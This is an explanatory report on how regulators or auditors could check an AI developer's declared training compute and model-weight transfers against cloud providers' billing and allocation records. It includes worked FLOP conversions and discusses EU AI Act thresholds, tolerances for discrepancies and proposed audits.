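# Checking compute use and model-weight transfers against the records of both parties

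## Who holds which record of compute use and weight transfers

The organisation that trains an AI model, its developer, makes claims that outsiders cannot easily check, including how much computing the training took and which companies received a copy of the model. The developer usually rented the chips from one company or sent the files to another, and that company (the counterparty) kept its own records. A verifier, meaning a regulator, auditor or treaty body, can therefore compare the two sets of records and look for an explanation of every difference. Accountants have long done this routinely with money, and call it reconciliation. For the most advanced AI it is still a proposal, though some parts of it already work. Nobody appears to have published a trial of the whole method on a large model.

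Suppose a developer rents 10,000 AI chips for 90 days from a hosting provider, a company that runs the hardware. The developer trains a model on them and sends a copy to a second hosting provider, which sells access to it. A year later the developer ends that arrangement and asks the second provider to delete its copy.

The first provider bills in accelerator-hours. One accelerator-hour is one AI chip reserved for a customer for one hour, whether busy or idle, so this rental comes to 21.6 million accelerator-hours. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call chip-hours the industry's standard billing metric. Rules about AI training tend to use FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are the individual additions and multiplications that the chips carry out. Converting the time chips were reserved into the number of operations they performed requires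 an estimate of how hard they worked.

The second provider mainly receives the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone who has the weights and the accompanying code can run the model. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, and comparing files of that size directly would mean handing one of them over. Instead, each side can compute a hash of its copy and check that the two hashes match, which shows that the files are identical. A hash is a string of a few dozen characters that changes if any bit of the file changes.

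The table lists the records such a case would usually leave. In the first four rows, "provider" means the company that rents out the chips, and in the last three it means the company that serves the model.

| Event | Developer's record | Provider's record | What neither ordinarily keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Signed copy, price, number of chips | Signed copy, customer's identity and billing details | What the developer will later run |
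| Allocation | Reservation, usage reports from the provider's dashboard | Chip type and number, hours of access, machines assigned | An agreed split of the hours by project |
| Training job | Code, settings, data versions, start and end times, hashes of the output | Power draw, network traffic, sometimes how busy each chip was | An entry, witnessed by both, that ties this job to that model |
| Invoice | Invoice received, payment made | Metering data, invoice issued, payment received | The total in FLOP |
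| Upload of weights | Time, recipient, size and hash of the files sent | Time, sender, size and hash of the files received | Proof that no copy went elsewhere |
| Deployment | Version released, any usage reports from the provider | Copies made, machines that serve them, customers' requests | A joint list of every copy |
| Deletion | Request, provider's confirmation | Log of the delete command | Proof that no copy survives |

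The table's best-documented entries are for the cloud provider, the company that rents out the chips. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) drew on conversations with providers and on the privacy policies of a sample ranging from Amazon and Google to small firms such as FluidStack. They found that providers already collect the hardware configuration and hours of use for billing, and judged these figures very hard or impossible for a customer to alter. Providers also log power draw and traffic between machines to keep the cluster healthy, and some log how busy each chip is. By design, they do not typically see the customer's code or data. No major provider publishes its exact procedure for measuring and invoicing use, so the table can list the kinds of record but not how any provider lays them out.

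*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what a developer could record about a run and cryptographically sign: the versions of data and code, the type of chip, the start and end times, a checksum of the training logs, and hashes of the output files. The signature ties this record to one exact set of files. The list includes neither the number of chips nor the total FLOP, which a verifier of compute would want first. A signature also shows only who made a statement and that nobody has changed it since, so it would not reveal that a developer had signed a false start time.

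Amazon is a real example of the second company. Its Bedrock service sells access to other developers' models. According to AWS's *Data protection* page, after a developer delivers a model, Amazon makes a full copy in accounts that its own staff run, with one account per developer in each region where Bedrock operates. The developer cannot enter those accounts or read their logs. The page uses the phrase "inference and training software", but the copy presumably includes the weights, since nobody can serve a model without them. One delivery may therefore produce several copies, and only Amazon's records would show how many.

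The contract, invoice and deletion rows follow ordinary commercial practice. The deletion row is the weakest, because a log entry can show that someone ran a delete command without showing whether a backup exists.

### Why the other party's record is evidence

An invoice is valuable to a regulator largely because the provider and the developer have their own reasons to agree on the number of hours supplied. The developer would complain if the invoice overstated the hours, and the provider would lose money if it understated them.

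Suppose the developer wants to report only half the computing it bought. It can easily edit its own logs, but the provider's metering data, copy of the invoice and bank receipts would still point to 21.6 million accelerator-hours. The provider would have to falsify those records too, and then either give up half its fee or collect the money another way, which would leave another record. Its staff would also have to stay silent. Baker and colleagues write that finance, procurement and legal employees are among those likely to know about a large undeclared stock of chips, and any of them could report it. They add that if a provider has a duty to report violations on its hardware and fails to do so, the failure may itself suggest complicity.

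This argument from incentives applies only to what is billed. The provider charges for reserved chips, so neither side has a financial stake in whether those chips trained a language model or simulated the weather. Under a flat reservation, neither has a stake in whether they ran at all. The two sides' opposed interests therefore protect the count of hours fairly well but the FLOP figure hardly at all.

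Billing does less to keep records of weight transfers accurate than it does for records of compute use. Providers meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster, and Heim and colleagues note that providers sometimes bill for it, so the sending provider's meter should show about two terabytes leaving around the date of the upload. But the charge would be the same for any other two terabytes. To identify which file moved, the verifier needs the hashes, which don't affect anyone's bill.

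A developer's record of its compute use may not be independent of its cloud provider's. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft give cloud customers tools for tracking their own usage. If a developer copies its hours from the provider's dashboard, the two records will match, but the match will prove nothing because only the provider measured the usage. Several leading developers also have close partnerships with their providers (OpenAI with Microsoft, for example, and Anthropic with Amazon and Google), and a provider that gains from its customer's success has less reason to contradict it. A developer that owns its cluster has no counterparty to hold a second record of the training run.

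### Did it happen, is the size right, is anything missing

A verifier with both sets of records needs to check whether each recorded event happened, whether its recorded size is right, and whether anything is missing.

Comparing both parties' records works best for checking whether an event happened. If the developer says it trained the model on the rented cluster between March and May, the provider's allocation record should show that the developer had the chips in those months, and the power readings should show that the chips were in use. If the developer says it delivered the weights on 1 June, the recipient should have a record of a delivery around that date, with the same hash as in the developer's record.

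Two honest parties can easily disagree about the size of a training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator that declares a run of 10^25 FLOP on chips that performed 1.5 × 10^25. Chips often repeat some calculations during training because that takes less memory than storing the results. The declared figure counts the arithmetic that the model needed, while the higher one counts everything the hardware did. But a verifier who accepts the difference without checking leaves unexplained an amount of compute half as large as the declared run, and a second, secret run could fit inside it.

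The hardest thing to establish is that the records are complete, because a missing entry leaves nothing to check. If the provider billed 21.6 million accelerator-hours and the developer's declared run accounts for 15 million, the other 6.6 million may have gone on failed starts, small experiments and idle time, or on another model. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) describes such a case, in which an auditor uncovers unreported activity by noticing that an organisation had more computing power available than it reported using.

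In compute accounting, the developer or the provider declares every use of the chips, and the verifier checks the declarations. The declared uses must add up to nearly all the compute the chips could have delivered, leaving too little for a forbidden run. This works because a chip-hour used for one job can't be used for another. But a developer keeps its copy of the weights after sending one out, and it can send out a hundred more without creating a discrepancy in any total. It is therefore much harder to show that every weight transfer has been declared than to show that all compute use has been.

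Even for compute, the sum covers only the chips that the verifier knows about. Baker and colleagues distinguish undeclared uses of known clusters from undeclared clusters. The provider's records are directly relevant to the first, but they don't help with a hidden data centre or a second rental from a different company. Heim and colleagues expect that some developers would split their work among several providers to escape the rules. A developer bent on cheating will pick the route with the least risk of discovery. Baker and colleagues' reasoning implies that the chance of a whole system of checks catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it on that route, however good the matching is elsewhere.

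### Where the idea comes from

The claims are worth checking because rules depend on them or may do so in the future. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required US developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and told cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained models of that size. A developer near that threshold has a reason to come in just under it. The United States also restricts exports of advanced chips to many countries, and renting chips abroad is one way around those restrictions. International limits on AI development are also possible, but Baker and colleagues think states may refuse to accept them unless they can confirm that their rivals are complying.

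Brundage and colleagues had a different concern. AI companies had published many ethical principles, but outsiders could not tell whether the companies followed them. In their report, which grew out of an April 2019 workshop, they called for "verifiable claims", meaning statements that could be false and that evidence could support or undermine. For compute, they thought the obstacle was measurement. There was no standard way to report it, so even a developer eager to be open could not give a figure comparable with another company's. They recommended that one or more laboratories account for the compute of a single project in great detail as a pilot, but they did not call for such reporting everywhere.

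The same report called cloud providers a promising place to intervene, since each one serves many customers. But it focused mostly on misuse and on extending the checks providers already made on who their customers were. It did not propose comparing the provider's records with the developer's claims, although its chapter on hardware discusses both. CSET observed that a company can use several banks and still produce one set of accounts under common rules, whereas there was no generally accepted standard for recording compute use. It suggested that providers issue usage reports in a shared format.

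Heim and colleagues describe how a developer's report could be checked against its compute provider's records. They give providers four roles in regulation, including record keeper and verifier. As record keepers, providers retain data that they largely collect already. As verifiers, they actively check what a customer has said. In one scenario, the law requires developers to report their compute use, and a developer tells its provider that it used a large allocation to train several smaller models and no large one. The provider compares this with the actual usage and flags any inconsistency for investigation. This saves the regulator work but leaves the check to a company that wants to keep the customer. An outside verifier would need the same records and would avoid that conflict of interest, but one more organisation would then see both parties' records.

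They also adopted the phrase "compute accounting", which Brundage and colleagues had used in 2020, but in a looser sense than the one above. They used it to mean estimating how much compute a customer consumed, without requiring that declared uses add up to the total. They rated that estimate feasible for large training runs with the data providers have, but thought it impossible at the time to check which code or data a customer ran without looking directly at the customer's material. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as checking a specific claim, as distinct from assessing a system in general, and lists the verification of compute workloads among the field's unsolved problems.

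## Converting two parties' records into the same unit of compute

Before a verifier can compare a provider's accelerator-hours with a developer's FLOP, it has to convert one into the other. The result has legal consequences in the European Union, where the AI Act presumes that a model could pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) give two formulas that developers may use to estimate training compute.

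One formula starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, and L is the time they ran, in seconds. H is the peak rate of one chip in FLOP per second, listed in the manufacturer's datasheet. U is utilisation, the average share of that peak the chips achieved. N × L equals the provider's accelerator-hours multiplied by 3,600. If the number of chips changed during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

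The other formula starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of weights (also called parameters) and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text on which the developer trained the model. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight needed to train on one token. The model first multiplies by each weight and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations. A backward pass then works out how each weight should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or four more. Some models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, and for those P should include only the active weights. Using the total for a model that activates a tenth of its weights would overstate the compute tenfold.

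The cloud provider knows N, L and H from its own records but usually has no access to P or D. It can therefore help to check the hardware formula without learning the model's design, which is one reason *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends that formula for regulation. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of several leading AI developers, accepts both methods but describes the formula based on the model as more precise and often preferable.

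The provider doesn't have a good value for U. Training a language model typically achieves between 20% and 60% of peak, according to Erben and colleagues, because chips wait for data to move through memory and for earlier calculations to finish. If the earlier rental of 21.6 million accelerator-hours used Nvidia H100s, whose peak is close to 10^15 FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers, the chips would perform 1.6 × 10^25 operations at 20% utilisation and 4.7 × 10^25 at 60%. The bill would be the same in both cases, but it does set an upper limit. Even at 100% utilisation the rental would yield 7.8 × 10^25 operations, so a 16-bit training run on these chips could not have reached 10^26 FLOP.

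### Llama 3.1 405B by both formulas

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, all of them active for every token. Erben and colleagues put its training at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by the simple formula, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Erben and colleagues' more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, a difference of 6% or 7% from the simple formula's result. The simple formula omits attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others in the same text, and attention takes more compute as texts get longer. Meta trained mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens and used texts of 131,000 tokens for only about 5% of the training, so the omission hardly matters here, though it would for a model trained mainly on very long texts. Erben and colleagues' educated guess is that later fine-tuning on example answers adds 3.5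 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1% of the total.

The paper reports that Meta used 16,384 H100s but gives neither the accelerator-hours nor the utilisation. The formula can still be used in reverse to find what a provider's record would have to contain if Meta had rented the chips. At their peak rate, 16,384 H100s would need 27 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. At 40% utilisation they would need 67 days, or 26.4 million accelerator-hours. They would need 45 days and 17.6 million hours at 60%, or 134 days and 52.8 million hours at 20%.

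Suppose the provider's record came to 53 million hours. Either the training was very inefficient, or half of the chips' computing went to something else. The verifier cannot tell which from the hours alone, so its conclusion depends on where it gets its value for utilisation.

### When the utilisation figure is not independent

The obvious place to get it is the developer, and that is a trap. Developers usually quote model FLOP utilisation, which compares the tokens processed per second with the most that the chips could have processed at their peak rate. Written out, with D/L as the tokens per second:

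U = 6 × P × (D/L) ÷ (N × H)

If the verifier puts this into the hardware formula, N, L and H cancel and the result is 6 × P × D, which does not depend on the provider's chips or hours. The two estimates will therefore agree exactly, even if the developer invented the number of tokens.

An independent value for utilisation has to come from another source. Some providers log how busy each chip is, but a chip can be busy all day while achieving 40% of its peak, so these logs measure the wrong quantity unless they count arithmetic operations. Erben and colleagues add that current tools cannot divide a chip's utilisation among several programs that share it. A verifier could instead estimate the utilisation a competent developer should have reached with this model on this cluster. Baker and colleagues list making that estimate and predicting the corresponding power draw among the open research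 problems.

Until someone solves this problem, a dishonest developer could hide compute behind a normal-looking invoice. On the 21.6-million-hour rental, it could report 25% utilisation, reach 50% in practice, and use the difference to train a second model. The difference is 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, almost twice the EU's threshold.

### Operations the model needed and operations the chips performed

Honest developers also produce two different totals for the same run, mainly because chips save memory by recomputing activations, the intermediate values of the forward pass, when the backward pass needs them. These repeated calculations do not make the finished model more capable.

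Recomputing every activation once adds a forward pass, or two operations per weight per token, which raises the 6 in the formula to 8. The chips then perform a third more arithmetic than the model needed. In the earlier case of 10^25 FLOP declared and 1.5 × 10^25 performed, full recomputation explains a total of only 1.33 × 10^25. The remaining 1.7 × 10^24 needs another explanation, such as a method that recomputes some activations more than once.

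The Frontier Model Forum excludes recomputation from the total and the Commission lets developers exclude it, so a declared figure may cover only the useful operations. Erben and colleagues say hardware estimates typically capture all computation, but they also define utilisation by tokens processed, which excludes recomputation. A verifier therefore has to ask which definition of utilisation a party used.

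The table shows the same rental at each stage, assuming that the final training run used 15 million of the 21.6 million hours, reached 40% model FLOP utilisation and recomputed every activation once.

| What the figure covers | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Peak capacity of the whole rental | 21.6 million hours × 3,600 × 10^15 | 7.8 × 10^25 |
| Whole rental at 40% utilisation | 7.8 × 10^25 × 0.4 | 3.1 × 10^25 |
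| All operations in the final run | 2.2 × 10^25 × 8/6 | 2.9 × 10^25 |
| Useful operations in the final run | 15 million hours × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4 | 2.2 × 10^25 |

Both parties report honestly in all of these rows. A provider that knew only its own hours and a typical utilisation would estimate 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, while the developer would correctly report 2.2 × 10^25. The gap of 9.5 × 10^24 comes from the 6.6 million hours outside the final run. It is just short of the EU's threshold, so the verifier would want to know what the chips did during those hours.

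The two parties' figures can also differ because of number format. Chips perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and both the Forum and the Commission count every operation equally, whatever its format. A provider that applied the 16-bit peak to an 8-bit run, using the developer's utilisation, would therefore report about half the true figure. Using the 8-bit peak would raise the ceiling on the rental from 7.8 × 10^25 operations to about 1.6 × 10^26, so a run of 10^26 could no longer be ruled out. Developers can change format during a run, so the verifier needs the hours spent in each. When models in different formats share the same chips, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the smallest format, which errs towards overstating the total.

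A chip failed about every three hours while Meta was training Llama 3, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that these failures reduced utilisation by only 1%. They expect a failure roughly every half hour on a cluster of 100,000 chips. They consider per-chip logs unwieldy at that scale and suggest that regulators accept averages for participation, utilisation and total runtime. Averages are practical, but they can conceal a few thousand chips that were doing something else.

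### Which compute the rules include

Abandoned runs are a bigger problem than broken chips, because they can take up a large part of a rental and the rules exclude them from the declared figure. The whole bill includes these runs, so a verifier can't compare it directly with the declared figure. In the table below, "silent" means that the Forum's brief does not mention the item.

| Use of compute | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission |
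|---|---|---|
| Passes that update the final model | Include | Include |
| Recomputed activations | Leave out | May leave out |
| Discarded branches and exploratory experiments | Leave out | May leave out |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | Silent | May leave out |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Silent | Include, even for samples thrown away |
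| Training a teacher or reward model | Silent | May leave out |
| Separately trained models that the developer combines | Include if it then trains them together | Include |

The provider's bill makes none of these distinctions. It covers every row that ran on the rented chips, and idle time as well.

The European Commission (2025) lists examples of compute that developers "need not" include in their totals and warns that the list may change, so one developer could count the compute used for evaluations while another left it out. The verifier has to know which items each figure contains before comparing them. The Commission expects developers to document their assumptions and estimation method, and this documentation is probably more useful for reconciliation than the total.

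Synthetic data, meaning training text that another model has written, can instead make the developer's total higher than the hosting provider's estimate. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the compute for all 100. The developer may have generated them on another company's chips, through a service that charges per request. Its declared total then includes FLOP that the hosting provider never supplied, so the provider's estimate will be too low even if the provider made no error. The Commission does not require developers to count the compute for publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data are hard to distinguish from other public text.

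When counting the compute used to generate data, Erben and colleagues would include only data that depends on the state of the model in training, and exclude data that any developer could reuse. They concede that this is hard to reconcile with the AI Act, whose recitals include synthetic data generation in training compute. Their example of model-dependent data comes from AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and training on that move took about 10^11 FLOP. A formula that counted only the training step would miss more than 99% of the compute.

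When officials drafted the AI Act, the initial training on large amounts of text made up 90% to 99% of a language model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now also use significant compute for synthetic data, reward models and training for step-by-step reasoning, and Epoch AI finds that regulatory frameworks often fail to account for it. The simple formula still works for each phase that updates the weights, but it covers a smaller share of the chips' work than it used to.

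Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger "teacher" model, raises a similar difficulty. The Commission allows the developer to leave the teacher's training compute out of the small model's total, even if it far exceeded the small model's own. Erben and colleagues would also leave out a finished teacher's training, but would count the passes the teacher makes while the small model learns from it. If the developer trained both models under the same rental, the small model's declared total could legitimately omit most of the billed compute. The verifier would look for the missing compute in a separate declaration for the teacher.

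The widest disagreement is over combined models. Erben and colleagues consider ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, that a developer joins into one large model. By default they would count only the largest component, which gives 10^25 FLOP, although they recognise that a developer could exploit this to hide compute. The Commission counts the training compute for all the combined weights, which gives 10^26 FLOP. A tenfold difference is too large for a measurement error allowance to cover, so the verifier first has to settle which training to count.

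### How much difference to accept

Even after the scope is settled, measurement error remains. Erben and colleagues compared the two formulas on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough detail, using data from the research group Epoch AI. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Erben and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the methods never differed by more than a factor of 2, even where the researchers had to guess some inputs. The spread across the 23 models suggests that a few pairs of estimates may have differed by more than that, so 2 is better read as a rough guide than as a limit.

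Agreement is also easier to reach in this comparison than it would be in a real inspection. The numbers on both sides came from developers' disclosures, not from a provider's separate records, and if a developer calculated its utilisation from tokens per second, the two estimates had to agree. None of the 23 had an obvious reason to deceive a regulator through these disclosures.

Regulators and industry tolerate errors of different sizes. The Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, such as ignoring minor operations inside the model. This limit applies to shortcuts in the arithmetic, not to uncertainty about hours or utilisation. The European Commission asks for an estimate that is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith for a run that took 1.04 ×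 10^25 and had crossed the 10^25 threshold. To be sure of staying below the threshold with that margin, it would have to report no more than about 7.7 × 10^24.

With a 30% margin, two honest estimates of the same compute can differ by a factor of up to about 1.86. If the true compute T lies within 30% of a reported figure R, then R is between T/1.3 and T/0.7, and the ratio of those limits is 1.3/0.7. The factor of 2 in the earlier comparison is only slightly larger, so it is hard to treat a gap of that size as evidence of lying.

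Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and that the regulator resolve the disagreement by using their geometric mean, the square root of their product. The annex to the same study specifies the harmonic mean instead, and the choice can determine whether a model exceeds a threshold. For estimates of 7.2 × 10^24 and 1.44 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25, just above the EU's threshold, and the harmonic mean is 9.6 × 10^24, just below it. Averaging makes some sense for deciding which rules apply to a model, but it is a poor tool for reconciliation because it hides the gap between the estimates, which the verifier needs to explain.

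They treat a gap of more than a factor of 10 as implausible and as evidence of non-compliance. That threshold is reasonable as an alarm but far too loose as a tolerance, because a developer that declared 10^25 FLOP could use almost ten times that amount without triggering it.

A more defensible scheme would match the verifier's response to the size of the gap. Once the verifier has removed differences of scope and has an independent value for utilisation, it could accept a gap of up to 30% without inquiry, since the Commission already allows an error of that size in a single report. Between 30% and a factor of 2, it should ask for the number format, the recomputation settings and the hours in each phase. Gaps of this size often have innocent explanations, but asking takes little effort. Above a factor of 2, the developer should have to explain the gap, and the verifier should treat the excess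 as unexplained compute until it does. These cut-offs are judgements based on limited data, and experience with real provider records might change them.

The tolerance needs an absolute limit as well as a percentage, because the discrepancy a percentage allows grows with the size of the run. For Llama 3.1 405B, 30% of 3.8 × 10^25 is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which would be enough to train another model above the EU's threshold. If a developer used C in total and the rule applies to runs above T, the accepted fraction has to stay below T/C. That limit is 26% for Llama and the EU threshold. For a developer that used 5 × 10^26 FLOP it is 2%, which is tighter than the Forum's allowance for arithmetic shortcuts and much smaller than the uncertainty in anyone's estimate of utilisation.

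At that scale, comparing FLOP totals cannot rule out a hidden run. The provider's hours are much more exact than any FLOP figure, so it is better for the verifier to assign the hours to individual jobs, allow only a small discrepancy in the total, and convert to FLOP only to decide whether a particular job crossed a threshold.

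## Matching a developer's compute claims to a provider's records

In this invented example, a hosting provider bills a developer for 12.0 million accelerator-hours in one quarter, and the developer declares a single training run that took 9.0 million. The verifier wants to account for the other 3.0 million. The procedure uses accelerator-hours until the last step.

### Putting the two sets of records side by side

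The verifier first establishes which legal entities and what period the check covers. A developer can rent chips through a subsidiary, a parent company or a reseller, and each may have its own account with the provider. If the verifier asks only about the company that signed the declaration, the records may match even though a subsidiary is running a second model through its own account. It is safer to list the entities from company registers and ask the provider for every account that belongs to any of them. The period needs exact start and end times in a stated time zone. On a cluster of about 5,400 chips, roughly the size implied by the example, a one-day disagreement about the dates amounts to about 130,000 chip-hours.

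The provider then hands over its invoices, its telemetry (automatic readings such as power draw) and its allocation logs, which show who held which machines and when. The developer hands over its declaration, its copies of the invoices and the log of its job scheduler, the software that assigns its programs to machines. Ideally, the verifier collects both sets of records before either party sees the other's, so that neither can edit its own to match.

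A match is no evidence that the records are accurate if both come from the same accounting system, as when a developer copies its hours from the provider's dashboard. *Operations structure for the management, control and support of the INFN-GRID/Grid.It production* describes an Italian scientific computing grid that kept the usage record of every completed job on two servers, one for the user and one for the computing site. The system copied the same record to both servers, so the copies could differ only if the copying failed.

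The provider identifies its customer by an account number and a list of machines, while the developer's log refers to projects and job names. To join the two, the verifier needs an identifier that appears in both, and the machine's own is probably the best candidate. The clocks also have to agree, or a job will seem to start before the developer had the machine. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, asks auditors in its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) to confirm that a provider gives each customer a unique identifier across all services, uses a reliable time source, and stores compute session logs where nobody can overwrite them, if feasible. Auditors should also check that the provider separates the allocation of machines from billing, which makes the allocation log and the invoice somewhat independent even though both come from the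 same company. The guidelines describe what auditors should look for and are not evidence that providers do these things.

### Contract, delivery and invoice

A careful accounts department pays a supplier only if the order, the record of what arrived at the warehouse, and the invoice agree. Accountants call this check a three-way match. It catches suppliers that bill for goods they never sent and employees who approve invoices for goods nobody ordered.

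*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) applies similar logic to AI chip shipments. The auditor would compare the export licence and commercial invoice with the carrier's bill of lading and the warehouse's receiving report. For rented compute, the allocation log takes the place of the receiving report. In the example, the contract and the allocation log both show 11.7 million hours for the quarter. The invoice shows 12.0 million because it includes 0.3 million hours from the end of the previous quarter that the provider had left off its earlier invoice.

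If the invoice exceeds the allocation log, the cause may be late billing, as here, or overcharging, or chips that the provider delivered to an account the verifier hasn't seen. If the log exceeds the invoice, the developer received chips that it did not pay for in the usual way. For instance, a provider that has invested in the developer might supply computing as free credits, which a verifier who compared only payments would miss. The verifier should therefore match quantities and use prices as a supporting check.

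Documents can agree and still be false. Avellar and Grunewald rate their export document checks low in effectiveness, meaning a moderately resourced adversary could defeat them alone. They also describe the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly staged non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers in place of equipment already smuggled to China. With rented compute, the weak point is again the delivery record, in this case the allocation log, because only the provider writes it, while both parties hold the contract and the invoice. The developer's scheduler log helps because it separately records which machines the developer could use.

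### Explaining the 3.0 million hours

The verifier now matches the developer's jobs to the provider's allocations, starting with cases where a single job and a single block of machines have the same start and end times. Long training runs rarely match one-to-one because they stop when hardware fails and restart on a slightly different set of machines. One line in the developer's declaration may correspond to hundreds of entries in the provider's log and to several monthly invoices.

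The verifier then has to match one entry to many. With enough small entries, some combination will add up to almost any total, so the grouped entries should match the single entry on machines and times as well as on the sum.

| Item | Million accelerator-hours | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Billed by the provider | 12.0 | Invoice, checked against contract and allocation log |
| Declared training run | −9.0 | Scheduler log, matched to allocated machines |
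| Other logged work | −1.5 | Scheduler log |
| Idle or failed nodes | −0.6 | Provider's power readings and repair records |
| Billing dates | −0.3 | Previous quarter's invoice and allocation log |
| Residual | 0.6 | None |

The billing-date item is the easiest to test. If the provider billed 0.3 million hours late, the previous quarter's invoice must fall short of that quarter's allocations by the same amount. The provider can also confirm most of the idle time without knowing anything about the developer's programs, because an idle chip draws much less power than a busy one and a failed machine should have a repair record.

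The 1.5 million hours of other work, such as small experiments and tests, have much weaker support because only the developer's log describes them. The provider can confirm that the chips were busy at those times, but a secret training run under false job names would keep them busy too.

That leaves 0.6 million hours, or 5% of the bill, without an explanation. Only now does the verifier need to convert to FLOP. With a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and 40% utilisation:

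0.6 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP

At full utilisation the result is about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take 2.8 million hours even at that unrealistic rate, so it cannot fit in the residual. Using 8-bit numbers would double the ceiling to 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still too little.

This conclusion narrowly holds even if the verifier entirely rejects the developer's claim of 1.5 million hours of other work. The unexplained total would then rise to 2.1 million hours, enough for at most 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP with 16-bit numbers or 1.5 × 10^25 with 8-bit. A hidden 8-bit run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 66% utilisation, a little above the usual range of 20% to 60%.

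It also covers only one quarter and one provider. A developer can save a half-trained model and resume training later. Five quarters with the same residual would have a combined ceiling of just over 10^25 FLOP, so the verifier should carry each residual forward. The arithmetic alone can't determine what an unmatched item means, and auditors have their own rules for deciding that.

### Why the conversion to FLOP comes last

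Suppose the verifier had converted both totals at the start. It takes the provider's 12.0 million hours and assumes 30% utilisation, a reasonable guess. The developer reports 40% for its 9.0 million hours. The results are:

12.0 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

9.0 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The two figures agree exactly even though 3.0 million hours are unaccounted for. This can happen without anyone lying, because plausible utilisation figures vary by a factor of three, enough to offset a difference in hours of this size.

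Converting hours to FLOP only at the end limits the uncertainty about utilisation to the residual hours. If utilisation is between 20% and 60%, the whole bill could represent 8.6 × 10^24 to 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a range wider than the EU's threshold of 10^25. The residual hours could represent only 4.3 × 10^23 to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Particle physicists have faced a milder form of this problem. The computing grid for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN combines facilities from many countries, and funding agencies want to know how much each one contributes. According to *HEPScore* (2023), the grid's accounting team multiplies the processor-seconds used by applications at each site by a benchmark score for the site's servers, and publishes the results monthly. The sites report their own benchmark scores. *Optimisation of ATLAS computing resource usage through a modern HEP Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports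 that researchers on the collider's ATLAS experiment measured performance directly and found significant discrepancies at several sites' job queues. A primary cause was that sites had not updated their declared values.

The grid's database stores the seconds and the benchmark separately, so a wrong benchmark need not affect the count of seconds. A verifier of AI compute should keep its records the same way. The physicists had an easier task than an AI verifier would, because their discrepancies came largely from neglect and a site could fix them by submitting a new number.

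### Audits built on the provider's records

Avellar and Grunewald propose a compute provisioning audit, which checks how much computing a cloud company supplied to each customer. They have in mind the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls. BIS might one day let foreign cloud companies buy American chips only if they limit how much computing they sell to certain customers. As of July 2026, US export rules did not directly regulate cloud access, so the audit anticipates a rule that does not yet exist. It has four steps, all of which fall to the provider:

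1. The provider compiles its allocation logs and its billing or usage records, linked to each customer's unique identifier. It adds telemetry, such as utilisation or power draw, where available.
2. It calculates each customer's FLOP with the hardware formula. If it can't measure utilisation, it assumes a default value or infers the compute from power consumption.
3. It adds up all the jobs for each customer and checks the total against the accelerator-hours it billed.
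4. Twice a year, it reports each customer's total FLOP to BIS or an accredited auditor, with billing and utilisation records as support.

Avellar and Grunewald rate this audit "novel", "medium" in effectiveness and "relatively invasive". Novel means that nobody currently uses it, for export controls or in other verification systems. Medium means that it provides meaningful assurance but a sophisticated actor could evade it. Relatively invasive means that it requires limited or remote access to a company's facilities or systems, without ongoing access to proprietary operational data. The ratings are their own judgement and are not based on tests. To limit the burden, they would apply the audit only to customers above some number of GPU-hours per quarter in high-risk jurisdictions, but they do not specify the number.

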